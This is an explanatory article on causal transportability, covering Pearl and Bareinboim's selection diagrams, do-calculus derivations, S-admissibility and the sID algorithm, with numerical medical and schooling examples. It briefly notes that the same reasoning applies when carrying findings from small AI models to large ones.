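# Causal transportability: when a finding from one population or system holds in another

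## Causal models and the problem of carrying a finding elsewhere

Causal transportability is the problem of deciding when a causal effect measured in one population holds in another, and of working out the effect there if it differs. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the formal theory at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the early 2010s, but the problem is much older. Doctors face it when they treat patients who differ greatly from the volunteers in a drug trial, and AI researchers face it when they experiment on a small model to learn about a large one.

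Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) begin *External Validity* with a randomized trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment on an outcome separately for each age group. Researchers want to know the effect in New York City, where they can observe people but cannot run a second trial. In the example, New Yorkers are older on average. Los Angeles is the source, the population in which researchers made the finding, and New York is the target, the population to which they want to apply it.

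Even if the trial is flawless, its result can be wrong for New York. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike apart from chance, so a difference in their outcomes reflects the treatment's effect, but only its effect on the people in the trial. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in people under 50 and by 30 points in people 50 and over. If 70% of the Los Angeles population is under 50, the average effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. If only half of New York's population is under 50, the average effect there is 20 points.

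In this example, age is an effect modifier, a variable whose value changes the size of a treatment's effect. If old and young people benefited equally, the age difference between the cities would not matter.

Whether a variable counts as an effect modifier also depends on how one measures the effect. A drug that halves everybody's risk lowers it from 40% to 20% in one group and from 10% to 5% in another. The risk ratio is the same in both groups, but the risk difference is 20 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transporting* that an analyst therefore cannot tell from a causal diagram alone which variables modify the effect on the scale of interest.

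### Internal and external validity

The psychologist Donald Campbell named the two halves of the problem internal and external validity in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, kept his definitions almost word for word. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this experiment. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect extends. Campbell and Stanley thought that the question of external validity, like the problem of induction, could never be answered completely.

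An experiment can show that a program worked for its participants and still leave open whether it would work elsewhere. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describe a trial that randomly assigned adults with intellectual disabilities either to the usual services or to training together with a real, potentially permanent job. The program raised both employment and earnings. But only 5% of the people who received an invitation letter volunteered, and the researchers screened out two thirds of those, leaving fewer than 2% of those invited. None of the 12 sites was in the American South. Gains were larger for participants with higher IQs, and those with IQs below 40 gained little or nothing. The participants were a rather unusual group, so an official in Alabama would still have to guess whether the program would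 work there.

*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists four ways a study can differ from its target: in the people, the setting, the treatment as staff deliver it, and the outcome as researchers measure it. Most statistical methods correct only for differences in the people and assume that the rest match. The resulting error can be large. Degtiar and Rose cite work by Bell and colleagues from 2016 as evidence that an unrepresentative sample can bias a trial's estimate for the target more than lack of randomization biases an observational study's.

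Researchers now usually distinguish generalizing a finding from transporting it. In 1988, the first report of the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin in male American doctors, discussed whether the benefit would extend to doctors who had not taken part and to men who were not doctors. The report called both "generalizability". Webster-Clark and colleagues use this example to explain the distinction. Extending the result to the doctors who had not taken part is generalizing, because they belong to the population from which the trial drew its participants. Extending it to men who were not doctors is transporting, because they could not have entered the trial.

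Sources differ on how to separate generalizing a finding from transporting it. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) uses eligibility, so applying the result to doctors who failed the trial's entry criteria would count as transporting it. Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, regard the two as ends of a continuum. The choice of label matters little, since the calculations are much the same.

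### Structural causal models

Reasoning about what two cities share requires a description of how outcomes come about in each. Pearl and Bareinboim use structural causal models, which have four parts: observed variables; background factors, written u, which stand for all influences from outside the model; a function for each observed variable that sets its value from its direct causes and background factors; and a probability distribution over the background factors. Each function represents a mechanism, the process in the world that produces that variable.

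Their simplest example has three variables:

z = f₁(u₁)

x = f₂(z, u₂)

y = f₃(x, u₃)

Let Z be the distance from a patient's home to the clinic, X the dose the patient takes and Y the patient's recovery. The functions in the model's equations can have any shape, and the model's claims lie in which variables each equation leaves out. The equation for Y leaves out Z, which means that distance affects recovery only through the dose. If a patient moved farther away while the dose and the other factors stayed fixed, recovery would not change. The causal diagram, Z → X → Y, shows only which variables appear in each equation, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

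The example also assumes that the three background factors are independent, but often they are not. Health-conscious patients may take the full dose and also exercise more. If nobody recorded health-consciousness, u₂ and u₃ are correlated, and dose and recovery have a hidden common cause. This is called latent confounding, and the diagram shows it as a dashed, double-headed arc between X and Y.

An intervention, written do(x₀), replaces the function for X with the constant x = x₀ and leaves the other functions unchanged. The new model yields P(y | do(x₀)), the distribution of recovery if every patient took dose x₀. That can differ from P(y | x₀), the distribution among patients who chose to take x₀. With the confounding just described, patients who choose the full dose recover better than the drug alone would explain.

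A randomized trial physically performs the same surgery by replacing f₂ with a coin toss. The surgery relies on modularity, the assumption that a mechanism keeps working as before unless somebody intervenes on it. Pearl and Bareinboim apply the same idea to a change of city. They add "selection nodes" to the diagram to mark the mechanisms that differ between Los Angeles and New York, and they treat the others as unchanged.

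### What a diagram allows one to compute

A causal effect is identifiable if the diagram and the available data together fix its value. More exactly, any two models that fit the assumptions and imply the same distribution of observed data must also imply the same effect.

A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose a hidden coin U comes up 0 or 1 with equal chance. In the first model, X copies U and Y copies X. In the second, X and Y both copy U. In both models, an observer sees that X and Y always agree and that each equals 1 half the time. But if we force X to 1, Y is certain to be 1 in the first model and equals 1 only half the time in the second. Both models fit a diagram with an arrow from X to Y and a dashed arc between them, so no amount of observational data can reveal the effect. A trial could reveal it, but New York has none, which is why we try to use the one from Los Angeles.

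Answering such questions for larger diagrams requires d-separation, a method for reading from a diagram which variables are independent of which. A path is any route along the arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and it transmits dependence unless something blocks it. On a chain such as Z → X → Y, conditioning on the middle variable (looking only at cases that share its value) blocks the path, so among patients on the same dose, distance doesn't help predict recovery. Conditioning on a common cause also blocks the path, as with age in X ← age → Y.

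A collider, a variable that two arrows on a path point into, behaves the opposite way. The path Z → X ← u₂ is blocked until the analyst conditions on X or on anything downstream of X. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coins and a witness who reports that at least one landed tails. Before the report, knowing how one coin landed gives no information about the other. After the report, anyone who learns that the first coin landed heads can be certain that the second landed tails. Adjusting for more variables is therefore not always safer. When a set of variables blocks every path between two others, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every model that fits the diagram.

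Pearl's do-calculus, from 1995, turns these readings into algebra with three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do. For any non-overlapping sets of variables X, Y, Z and W in the diagram, each rule applies when X and W together d-separate Z from Y after certain arrows are erased.

Rule 1 adds or drops an observation. Erase the arrows into X. If the separation holds, knowing Z adds nothing about Y:

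P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation. Erase the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z, which removes Z's own influence and leaves only the routes by which something else could link Z to Y. If the separation holds, seeing Z take a value is as good as setting it:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

Rule 3 adds or drops an action. Erase the arrows into X, and then the arrows into every member of Z that is not an ancestor of W in what remains. If the separation holds, setting Z makes no difference to Y:

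P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

In an example observational study of a single city, age (Z) influences both who gets treated (X) and who recovers (Y), with no hidden confounding. By ordinary probability, P(y | do(x)) is the sum over age groups z of P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)). The first factor equals P(y | x, z) by Rule 2, because after the arrows out of X are erased, the only path left between X and Y runs through age, and conditioning on age blocks it. The second factor equals P(z) by Rule 3, because treating people does not change how old they are. The effect is therefore the sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z), which contains no do and so can be estimated from observational data.

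In 2006 Shpitser and Pearl and, separately, Huang and Valtorta proved that the calculus is complete for causal effects of this kind. If no sequence of the three rules removes the do-operator, no formula exists, and the analyst has to run an experiment or make a further assumption, such as a linear relation.

### From threats to licenses

Pearl and Bareinboim describe most earlier writing on external validity as consisting of "threats", accounts of what might go wrong. Campbell and Stanley listed twelve factors that jeopardize validity, four of which concern external validity. One of the four is that a test given before the treatment may sensitize people to it, so the result may not hold for people who never took the test. Shadish and colleagues add that researchers should ask how a threat would apply in their study, whether it is plausible or merely possible, and whether it pushes in the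 direction of the observed result. Asking these questions is good practice and can raise or lower doubt about a finding, but it does not produce an estimate of the effect in New York.

Pearl and Bareinboim asked what must be true for a finding to transfer legitimately from one population to another. They call the answers "licensing assumptions". Once these are in the diagram, researchers can use the do-calculus to look for a way to transfer the finding. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) explains that ordinary identification aims to eliminate the do-operator, while transport aims to separate it from the variables that mark differences between the populations. Every experimental term then comes from the source, and whatever differs comes from observing the target. A successful derivation ends in a transport formula, which shows how to combine the two.

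They also suggest that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because citing a threat looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites attack.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw the contrast with earlier work a little too sharply. In their footnotes, they credit Hernán and VanderWeele with working out such conditions in 2011 for treatments that come in several versions, and they trace the practice of reweighting results by age back a century, to demography. The older practice lacked an account of why effects within an age group should stay the same from one city to the next. The diagram makes the analyst commit to an answer, and this commitment is also the method's weakest point. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that the analyst must already know, at least roughly, which mechanisms may differ between the two populations, and that this takes more knowledge than drawing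 a diagram of either population alone.

When the source and the target are AI models, we need a few more terms. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers usually set them by gradient descent. A program calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error on a batch of examples, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

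## Selection diagrams and what they assert

The do-calculus works on one causal diagram, but Los Angeles and New York each have a causal model of their own. Pearl and Bareinboim combine the two in a selection diagram. Let M be the model of the source and M* the model of the target, and suppose that both have the same causal diagram G. The analyst then builds the selection diagram D in two steps:

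1. Copy every arrow and dashed arc of G.
2. Add an arrow from a new node S to a variable wherever that variable's function, or the distribution of its background factors, might differ between M and M*.

Suppose recovery depends on a drug and on unrecorded diet. If New York's hospitals provide better aftercare, the function for recovery differs between the cities. If the hospitals are alike but New Yorkers eat better, the function is the same but the background factors differ. In both cases, the diagram has an arrow from S to recovery.

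The new nodes are selection nodes, and most authors draw them as squares. They aren't ordinary random variables, as *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) points out. S works like a switch between the cities, and setting it to s* gives New York:

P*(v | do(x)) = P(v | do(x), s*)

The asterisk on P marks a distribution in New York, so the left side is what a trial there would find. If an outcome under treatment is independent of S, it has the same distribution in both cities. d-separation can show whether this independence holds.

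### The missing nodes

In 2012 Pearl required a selection node wherever a discrepancy "exists". The later papers require one wherever a discrepancy "might exist", so an analyst who doesn't know whether a mechanism differs has to draw the node. The later rule is safer because leaving out a necessary node can make the diagram false. An unnecessary node can't do that, although it can make a finding harder to transfer.

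The assumptions therefore lie in the S nodes that the analyst leaves out. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, compare them to the missing arrows of an ordinary causal diagram. If S points only at age, the analyst claims that 60-year-olds in New York would respond to the treatment just as 60-year-olds in Los Angeles did. This is a strong claim, because it covers both cities' hospitals, diets, air and other medicines, and anything else that affects recovery but isn't in the diagram.

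At the other extreme, an analyst who knows of no shared mechanism has to put a selection node on every variable. The Los Angeles trial then contributes nothing, and the analyst can compute only the New York effects that are identifiable from New York's own observational data.

### Three diagrams for two cities

Pearl and Bareinboim draw three selection diagrams for Los Angeles and New York. In each, treatment X affects outcome Y, a dashed arc joins X and Y, and S points to a third variable, Z. The diagrams differ in what Z is.

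In the age diagram, Z is age. Older people seek treatment more often and have different outcomes, so arrows run from age to X and to Y. S points at age because New Yorkers are older.

In the language diagram, Z is a person's language skill, and nobody measured age in either city. Age still influences both treatment and outcome. It also influences skill, which affects neither treatment nor outcome. The two cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age, so S points to skill.

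In the marker diagram, the treatment affects the disease both directly and through Z, a biological marker such as cholesterol. S points at Z because the marker responds differently to the treatment in New York, perhaps because of diet.

### Testing for S-admissibility

A set of variables T is S-admissible if T and X together d-separate Y from every selection node, once the analyst has erased all arrows into X. The erasure reflects the experiment, in which the researcher and not the patient determines X. By Rule 1 of the do-calculus we can then drop S:

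P*(y | do(x), t) = P(y | do(x), t)

Among people with the same values of T, the effect is the same in both cities. Applying the test means erasing the arrows into X, listing the paths from S to Y, and looking for measured variables that block them all.

In the age diagram, the only path is S → age → Y. Conditioning on age blocks it, so age is S-admissible. The effect within each age group carries over to New York, although the average effect across all ages may not.

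In the language diagram, the path is S → skill ← age → Y. Skill is a collider, so the path is blocked without conditioning on anything. The empty set is therefore S-admissible, and the Los Angeles result holds in New York without adjustment. Conditioning on skill would open the path, because a New Yorker with a given level of skill is probably younger than a person in Los Angeles with the same skill, and age changes how people respond. Adjusting for skill because the cities differ in it would therefore give a wrong result for New York.

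The marker diagram has two paths from S to Y, S → marker → Y and S → marker ← X → Y. Conditioning on the marker blocks the first path but opens the second, where the marker is a collider. Also conditioning on the treatment X blocks the second path, which is why the definition includes the treatment. The marker is therefore S-admissible. However, calculating the average effect in New York also requires knowing how the treatment changes the marker there.

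Statisticians often use a similar condition called S-ignorability. It requires that, among people with the same Z, the outcome each would have under treatment x is independent of S. Pearl shows in *Generalizing Experimental Findings* (2015) that the two conditions agree when Z and S precede treatment but can disagree when treatment affects Z. In his example, education and training both raise a person's skill, and only skill determines salary. Among people who reach the same skill level after an experimenter assigns them x years of education, training gives no further information about salary, so skill is S-admissible. S-ignorability concerns people who have that skill level today, and what they would earn if they had received x years of education instead. Their skill would then differ by an amount that depends on their training, so S-ignorability fails. Requiring S-ignorability would also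 rule out the marker, although it is usable.

Some diagrams have no S-admissible set. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) discusses a program that gave schools an extra teacher to tutor children who had fallen behind. Banerjee and colleagues tested it in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai. The program improved math scores about equally in both cities but improved language scores less in Mumbai. Banerjee and colleagues attributed the smaller language gain to better initial reading skills in Mumbai, where families were wealthier and schools better equipped.

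If S points only at family income, and income affects achievement, income is S-admissible. It no longer is if an unrecorded variable, such as parents' schooling, causes both income and achievement. Conditioning on income then opens the path S → income ← parents' schooling → achievement, but without conditioning on income, the path S → income → achievement stays open. Unless the schools' better equipment affects achievement only through a measured variable, S should also point at achievement, and then no set of variables can separate S from achievement.

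### Why the data cannot place the nodes

The age and language diagrams can fit the same data. Suppose the drug isn't on sale in either city, so nobody outside the trial takes it, and that without it people recover equally often whatever their Z. In the Los Angeles trial, people with a high Z benefit more than those with a low Z. A survey shows that a high Z is more common in New York than in Los Angeles.

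If Z is age, New York has more of the people whom the drug helps most, so the average effect there is larger. If Z is language skill and the two cities have the same age distribution, the effect in New York is the same as in Los Angeles. The trial and survey data could be identical in both cases, so the analyst needs to know what Z is and why it differs.

Skill may also depend on age in the same way in both cities, with New Yorkers being older. S then points at age, which nobody measured. Pearl writes that adjustment is necessary here, but adjusting for skill would not generally be enough. The path S → age → Y doesn't pass through skill, so conditioning on skill can't block it.

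Data can sometimes rule a diagram out. Suppose some people in both cities already take the drug. The age diagram then implies that people of the same age show the same joint pattern of treatment and outcome in both cities, while the language diagram implies that the two cities as a whole show the same pattern. Researchers can check both predictions, and Pearl and Bareinboim note that standard methods exist for testing a selection diagram against data. But a diagram that passes may still be wrong, and these checks no longer apply if the cities might also differ in who takes the drug.

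### Differences in who takes the treatment

Cities usually differ in who takes a treatment. New Yorkers might live closer to clinics or have better insurance, and S would then point at X. When the finding comes from a randomized trial, we can ignore that arrow, because the test for S-admissibility begins by removing it. The trial measured the effect of assigning the treatment, which is also the effect we want for New York, so it doesn't matter how people in either city normally come to take it.

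But this fails if the difference affects anything besides uptake. If New Yorkers take the drug more often because they are more health-conscious, a hidden common cause of treatment and recovery differs between the cities. The definition then requires S to point at Y as well, and randomization in Los Angeles does not remove that arrow.

The treatment itself can also differ between populations. Pilot programs often employ unusually well-qualified staff, and a government can't find enough of them when it expands the program. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* treats the quality of delivery as a variable between treatment and outcome, with S pointing at it. We can't ignore this S node, because the test erases only arrows into X.

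### What the two models must share

A selection diagram requires that the same variables describe both populations and mean the same thing in each. In the basic definition, the two models also share every arrow. Bareinboim and Pearl state this as the assumption that each equation has the same inputs in both populations, although the functions may differ in any way.

Small differences between the two populations' diagrams are easy to handle. If doctors in Los Angeles consider age when they prescribe and doctors in New York don't, the analyst can keep the arrow from age to treatment and add a selection node at treatment, because a function may ignore one of its inputs. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) therefore includes every arrow that appears in either population's diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest starting from the target's diagram instead, but they later cautioned that this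 approach needs a more elaborate representation if the source has arrows that the target lacks.

Reversed causation is harder to represent because a causal diagram can't contain a loop. Suppose patients in Los Angeles receive a fixed dose, which changes their marker, while doctors in New York measure the marker and choose the dose accordingly. The combined diagram would have arrows in both directions between dose and marker. Pearl and Bareinboim leave these cases outside their theory. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) excludes them by requiring the variables to occur in the same time order in both populations. In this example, an analyst could split the marker into two variables, one measured before the dose and one after, but that would be a new diagram with new assumptions.

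### Sampling selection bias

Despite their name, selection nodes don't represent the selection of people into a study. A study has sampling selection bias when it misrepresents its own population because some people were more likely to enter it or stay in it. Researchers often use the letter S for this too, and *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* uses the name "selection diagram" for both problems.

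A selection node in the transport problem has only outgoing arrows, because whatever distinguishes New York from Los Angeles affects the variables, whereas a sampling node has incoming arrows, because people's characteristics affect whether they end up in the data. Correcting for sampling bias therefore means generalizing a finding within one population, not transporting it to another.

Both can occur in the same study. *Adjustment Criteria for Generalizing Experimental Findings* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, 2019) describes trials of antidepressants in young people that led the US Food and Drug Administration to require a strict warning. Participants who took the drugs had about twice as many suicidal thoughts and behaviors as those in the control groups. After the warning, reports suggested that prescriptions fell and suicidal events rose, and several observational studies found a lower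 risk among patients who took the drugs.

One possible explanation is that the participants differed from ordinary patients in ethnicity, race and income. Another is that the trials excluded young people with a high initial risk of suicide. Correa and colleagues draw the population difference as a square node T pointing at the background characteristics, and the exclusion as an arrow from initial risk to a round node S. In their diagram, adjusting for both initial risk and background characteristics corrects both problems. In practice, the trials would also need to include at least some high-risk participants, because otherwise there would be no results from them to reweight.

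Sampling bias can also arise after randomization. Correa and colleagues give the example of a randomized trial of a gene therapy for leukemia. The therapy lowers patients' blood cell counts, which leads to infections that make some patients drop out. If unmeasured factors affect both the infections and the leukemia, the patients who remain have unrepresentative outcomes.

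## Deriving a transport formula

Once the analyst has drawn a selection diagram, deciding whether a finding carries over is a mathematical problem. An effect is transportable if the diagram, the source's experimental and observational data, and the target's observational data determine its value in the target. More exactly, any two pairs of models, each with one model for Los Angeles and one for New York, that fit the diagram and imply the same data must also imply the same effect in New York. This extends the definition of identifiability to two cities. Both definitions ignore sampling error by treating every distribution as known exactly.

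### Direct and trivial transport

In two simple cases, data from one city are enough. One is direct transport, where the effect is the same in both cities and the analyst can use the Los Angeles result unchanged. This holds whenever the empty set is S-admissible. The economist Charles Manski's 2007 definition of external validity amounts to direct transport. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that his definition doesn't allow for correcting a result with data from the target.

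Transport is trivial when New York's own observational data identify the effect. Suppose S points at recovery, perhaps because the hospitals differ, but nothing confounds treatment and recovery. The Los Angeles trial then doesn't reliably predict recovery in New York, but the New Yorkers who take the drug are comparable to those who don't. P*(y | do(x)) therefore equals P*(y | x), which we can estimate from hospital records.

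Most problems require data from both cities. The usual method splits the effect into pieces until each one transports either directly or trivially.

### Reweighting by age

In the age diagram, S points only at age, Z. We start from the effect in New York and rewrite it one step at a time, with Σ_z standing for a sum over all age groups:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*) (setting S to s* gives New York)

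= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) × P(z | do(x), s*) (ordinary probability)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x), s*) (Rule 1, because age is S-admissible)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | s*) (Rule 3, because treatment does not change anybody's age)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z) (the age distribution in New York)

The trial gives the recovery rate in each age group, and a New York census gives the weights. The same derivation works for any S-admissible set of variables measured before treatment.

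To get the effect of the drug, we apply the formula once with treatment and once without, and subtract. The weights are the same both times, so we can average the age-specific effects directly. In the first example, the effect was 0.10 in the young and 0.30 in the old, so the average was 0.16 in a city that is 70% young. With the same age-specific effects, the average in a city that is 40% young is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22.

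### Why language skill gives no adjustment or no answer

In the language diagram, S points at skill, and nobody measured age. The derivation takes two lines:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

= P(y | do(x)) (Rule 1, because the collider at skill blocks the only path from S to Y)

The Los Angeles effect therefore holds in New York unchanged. If S points at age instead, we saw that adjusting for skill isn't enough. We can't get the effect from New York's own records either, because age influences both who takes the drug and how well they recover. We therefore can't derive a transport formula unless someone measures age.

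An example shows what goes wrong if the analyst reweights by skill. Suppose half of Los Angeles is young, and the drug's effects are again 0.10 in the young and 0.30 in the old, so the average effect is 0.20. In Los Angeles, 20% of the young and 80% of the old have the skill. Most skilled people there are old, so the average effect is 0.26 among the skilled and 0.14 among the unskilled. In a survey, 70% of New Yorkers have the skill. Reweighting by skill gives 0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.224.

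The reweighted figure would be wrong in either of two cases, both consistent with the survey result of 70%. If New York had the same age distribution as Los Angeles and 60% of its young people had the skill, the true effect would be 0.20. If skill depended on age exactly as it does in Los Angeles and five sixths of New Yorkers were old, the true effect would be about 0.27.

### Reweighting by a marker

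In the marker diagram, the drug affects heart disease both directly and through cholesterol, Z, and cholesterol responds differently to the drug in New York:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) × P(z | do(x), s*) (ordinary probability)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x), s*) (Rule 1, because the marker is S-admissible)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | x, s*) (Rule 2, because nothing confounds treatment with marker)

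= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x) (observed in New York)

Because the drug changes cholesterol, Rule 3 cannot remove the treatment from P(z | do(x), s*) the way it did for age. The weights therefore come from New Yorkers who already take the drug, so the formula can be used only if some of them do.

Let Y be avoiding heart disease, and suppose the trial finds that the probability of Y is 0.6 for treated patients whose cholesterol falls below a threshold and 0.2 for other treated patients. If half the treated patients in Los Angeles get below the threshold, the overall probability of Y under treatment there is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. If 80% of treated patients in New York do, the probability there is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

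So far we have only the outcome under treatment. Suppose that without the drug, 30% of people in both cities are below the threshold, and that the probability of avoiding heart disease is 0.5 for them and 0.1 for everybody else. The overall probability without treatment is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, so the drug raises the probability by 0.18 in Los Angeles and 0.30 in New York. Averaging the differences at each cholesterol level, as we did with age, would give 0.10 in both cities, because treated patients do better by 0.10 at each level. That average leaves out the benefit of moving people below the threshold.

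The formula requires that there be no confounding between treatment and marker or between marker and outcome. If health-conscious people both take the drug and eat better, cholesterol among New York's drug users partly reflects their diets, and P*(z | x) no longer measures the drug's effect on cholesterol. If a hidden factor affects both cholesterol and heart disease, conditioning on cholesterol opens a path from S to the outcome, and the marker is no longer S-admissible. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that no transport formula exists for this diagram with either kind of confounding. But confounding between treatment and marker is often fixable. If investigators can run a short trial in New York that measures only cholesterol, they can estimate P*(z | do(x)) directly and use it in place of P*(z | x).

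If the drug worked only by lowering cholesterol, New York wouldn't need the Los Angeles trial. *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) draws the marker diagram this way, without a direct arrow from treatment to disease; adding one would make the trial necessary. Without that arrow, the effect is trivially transportable, meaning it can be estimated from New York's records alone. The analyst uses the front-door criterion, which works even though a hidden factor confounds treatment with disease. This involves estimating the drug's effect on cholesterol, estimating cholesterol's effect on disease by comparing people on the same treatment, and combining the two.

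### The reduction theorem

In the last line of each derivation, no term contains both the do-operator and a selection node. Pearl and Bareinboim proved more generally that an effect is transportable if the do-calculus and ordinary probability can turn P(y | do(x), s) into an expression in which S appears only as a conditioning variable in terms without do.

The proof follows from the data each term requires. A term that contains S but no do-operator is a distribution that investigators can observe in New York, and a term that contains a do-operator but no S is the result of an experiment in Los Angeles. Investigators can therefore compute any expression built only from such terms, and possibly observational data from Los Angeles, using the data they already have. A term such as P(z | do(x), s*) contains both, and estimating it directly would require an experiment in New York.

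For effects of the form P*(y | do(x)), the converse is also true, so if no such expression exists, the effect is not transportable. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the right sequence of rules or when to stop looking, so it is mainly useful for checking a derivation someone has already found.

### A recursive criterion

Pearl and Bareinboim offer a simpler procedure that works for many diagrams. It replaces a question about the outcome with a question about some variable closer to the treatment. P*(y | do(x)) is transportable if any one of these conditions holds:

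1. The effect is trivially transportable.
2. There is an S-admissible set Z, which the treatment may affect, and P*(z | do(x)) is transportable.
3. There is a set W that makes the treatment irrelevant to the outcome, in the sense Rule 3 requires, and P*(w | do(x)) is transportable.

Under condition 2, the effect is Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x)). Under condition 3, it is Σ_w P*(y | w) × P*(w | do(x)). In both cases, the analyst then applies the same three conditions to the starred term that contains do(x).

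Their two-step example has the chain X → W → Z → Y, with S pointing at Z. Let X be the dose a patient takes, W the concentration of the drug in the blood, Z cholesterol and Y heart disease. S points at Z because diet makes cholesterol respond to the drug differently in New York. Suppose hidden factors confound the dose with both the blood concentration and heart disease, so New York's own records can't identify the dose's effect on heart disease.

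We first look for an S-admissible set. Cholesterol qualifies, because S affects heart disease only through it. Condition 2 gives

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x))

We now need the effect of the dose on cholesterol in New York. The dose affects cholesterol only through the blood concentration, and nothing confounds concentration with cholesterol. Once we know the concentration, the dose gives no further information about cholesterol, so condition 3 applies:

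P*(z | do(x)) = Σ_w P*(z | w) × P*(w | do(x))

That leaves the effect of the dose on the blood concentration. S has no open path to W, so this effect transports directly, and P*(w | do(x)) = P(w | do(x)). Substituting everything back gives

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × Σ_w P(w | do(x)) × P*(z | w)

Suppose that a full dose produces a high blood concentration in 70% of the Los Angeles patients. In New York, cholesterol is below the threshold in 90% of people with a high concentration and 30% of people with a low one. Under a full dose, cholesterol would be below the threshold in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of New Yorkers. With the trial's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 from the marker example, 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 48.8% would avoid heart disease.

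The procedure always ends because the diagram is finite and has no loops, and each step moves closer to the treatment. The analyst either can't go further or reaches a variable whose response to the treatment is known. If the treatment doesn't affect a variable z, then P*(z | do(x)) equals P*(z).

Getting stuck doesn't prove that the effect is untransportable, because there are diagrams that permit transport although none of the three conditions reveals it.

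### The complete algorithm

In *Transportability of Causal Effects* (2012), Bareinboim and Pearl gave a necessary and sufficient condition for transportability and a procedure for applying it. In their 2013 paper on a general algorithm, they call the procedure sID. The analyst enters the selection diagram, the treatment and outcome of interest, the observational distribution of the target, and the experimental distributions of the source. The algorithm returns a transport formula or, if it fails, the part of the diagram that caused the failure.

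sID discards variables that can't influence the outcome, sets the treatment aside, and divides the remaining variables into clusters connected by dashed arcs, which mark hidden common causes. The effect then breaks into one factor per cluster, namely the distribution of that cluster's variables when an experimenter fixes all the others. For each factor, the algorithm checks whether the target's observations identify it or whether it is the same in the source. If neither holds, it divides the factor further where it can.

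In the marker diagram, the marker and the outcome share no hidden cause, so each forms its own cluster. The marker's factor simplifies to P*(z | do(x)) because heart disease doesn't affect cholesterol in this diagram, and it can be computed from New York's records as P*(z | x). The outcome's factor is the distribution of heart disease when an experimenter fixes both the drug and cholesterol. S affects the outcome only through cholesterol, so this factor is the same in both cities. Because nothing confounds cholesterol with heart disease, it can be computed from the Los Angeles trial as P(y | do(x), z). Multiplying the factors and summing over cholesterol levels gives the formula we derived by hand.

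Bareinboim and Pearl proved that sID is sound, meaning every formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. So when sID fails, no other method can derive a formula from the same diagram and the same kinds of data, because there are two pairs of models that match on everything investigators could observe but differ on the effect. Bareinboim and Pearl also proved that the do-calculus is complete for transporting effects of the form P*(y | do(x)). *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (2018) later used this result to study experiments that measure a substitute for the outcome.

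sID is complete only relative to the assumptions in the diagram. If the diagram omits a necessary selection node, sID can return a formula that is wrong for New York. sID also allows the functions in the model to have any shape, so every variable might be an effect modifier. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a worst-case analysis and note that an analyst who assumes, for example, that certain variables don't interact may be able to transport more. Finally, sID assumes that investigators can run any experiment in the source. Bareinboim and Pearl covered limited experiments in a separate paper.

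### Deciding what to measure

Researchers can derive a transport formula before collecting data and use it to plan their studies. In the two-step example, the formula uses only P*(z | w) from New York, so a survey there needs to record blood concentration and cholesterol but not doses or heart disease. In the trial, one group of patients could supply the effect of the dose on blood concentration, and another the rate of heart disease at each cholesterol level. Pearl and Bareinboim note that this lowers the cost of measurement and the variability due to sampling.

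The savings can be larger in bigger diagrams. One of their examples has seven variables and two selection nodes, and its formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × Σ_w P*(z | w) × Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) × P*(t)

Two of the seven variables, U and V, don't appear in the formula, so investigators don't have to measure them in either city, even though one of the selection nodes points at U. In New York, they need only the distribution of T and the relation between W and Z, so they don't have to measure the treatment or the outcome there.

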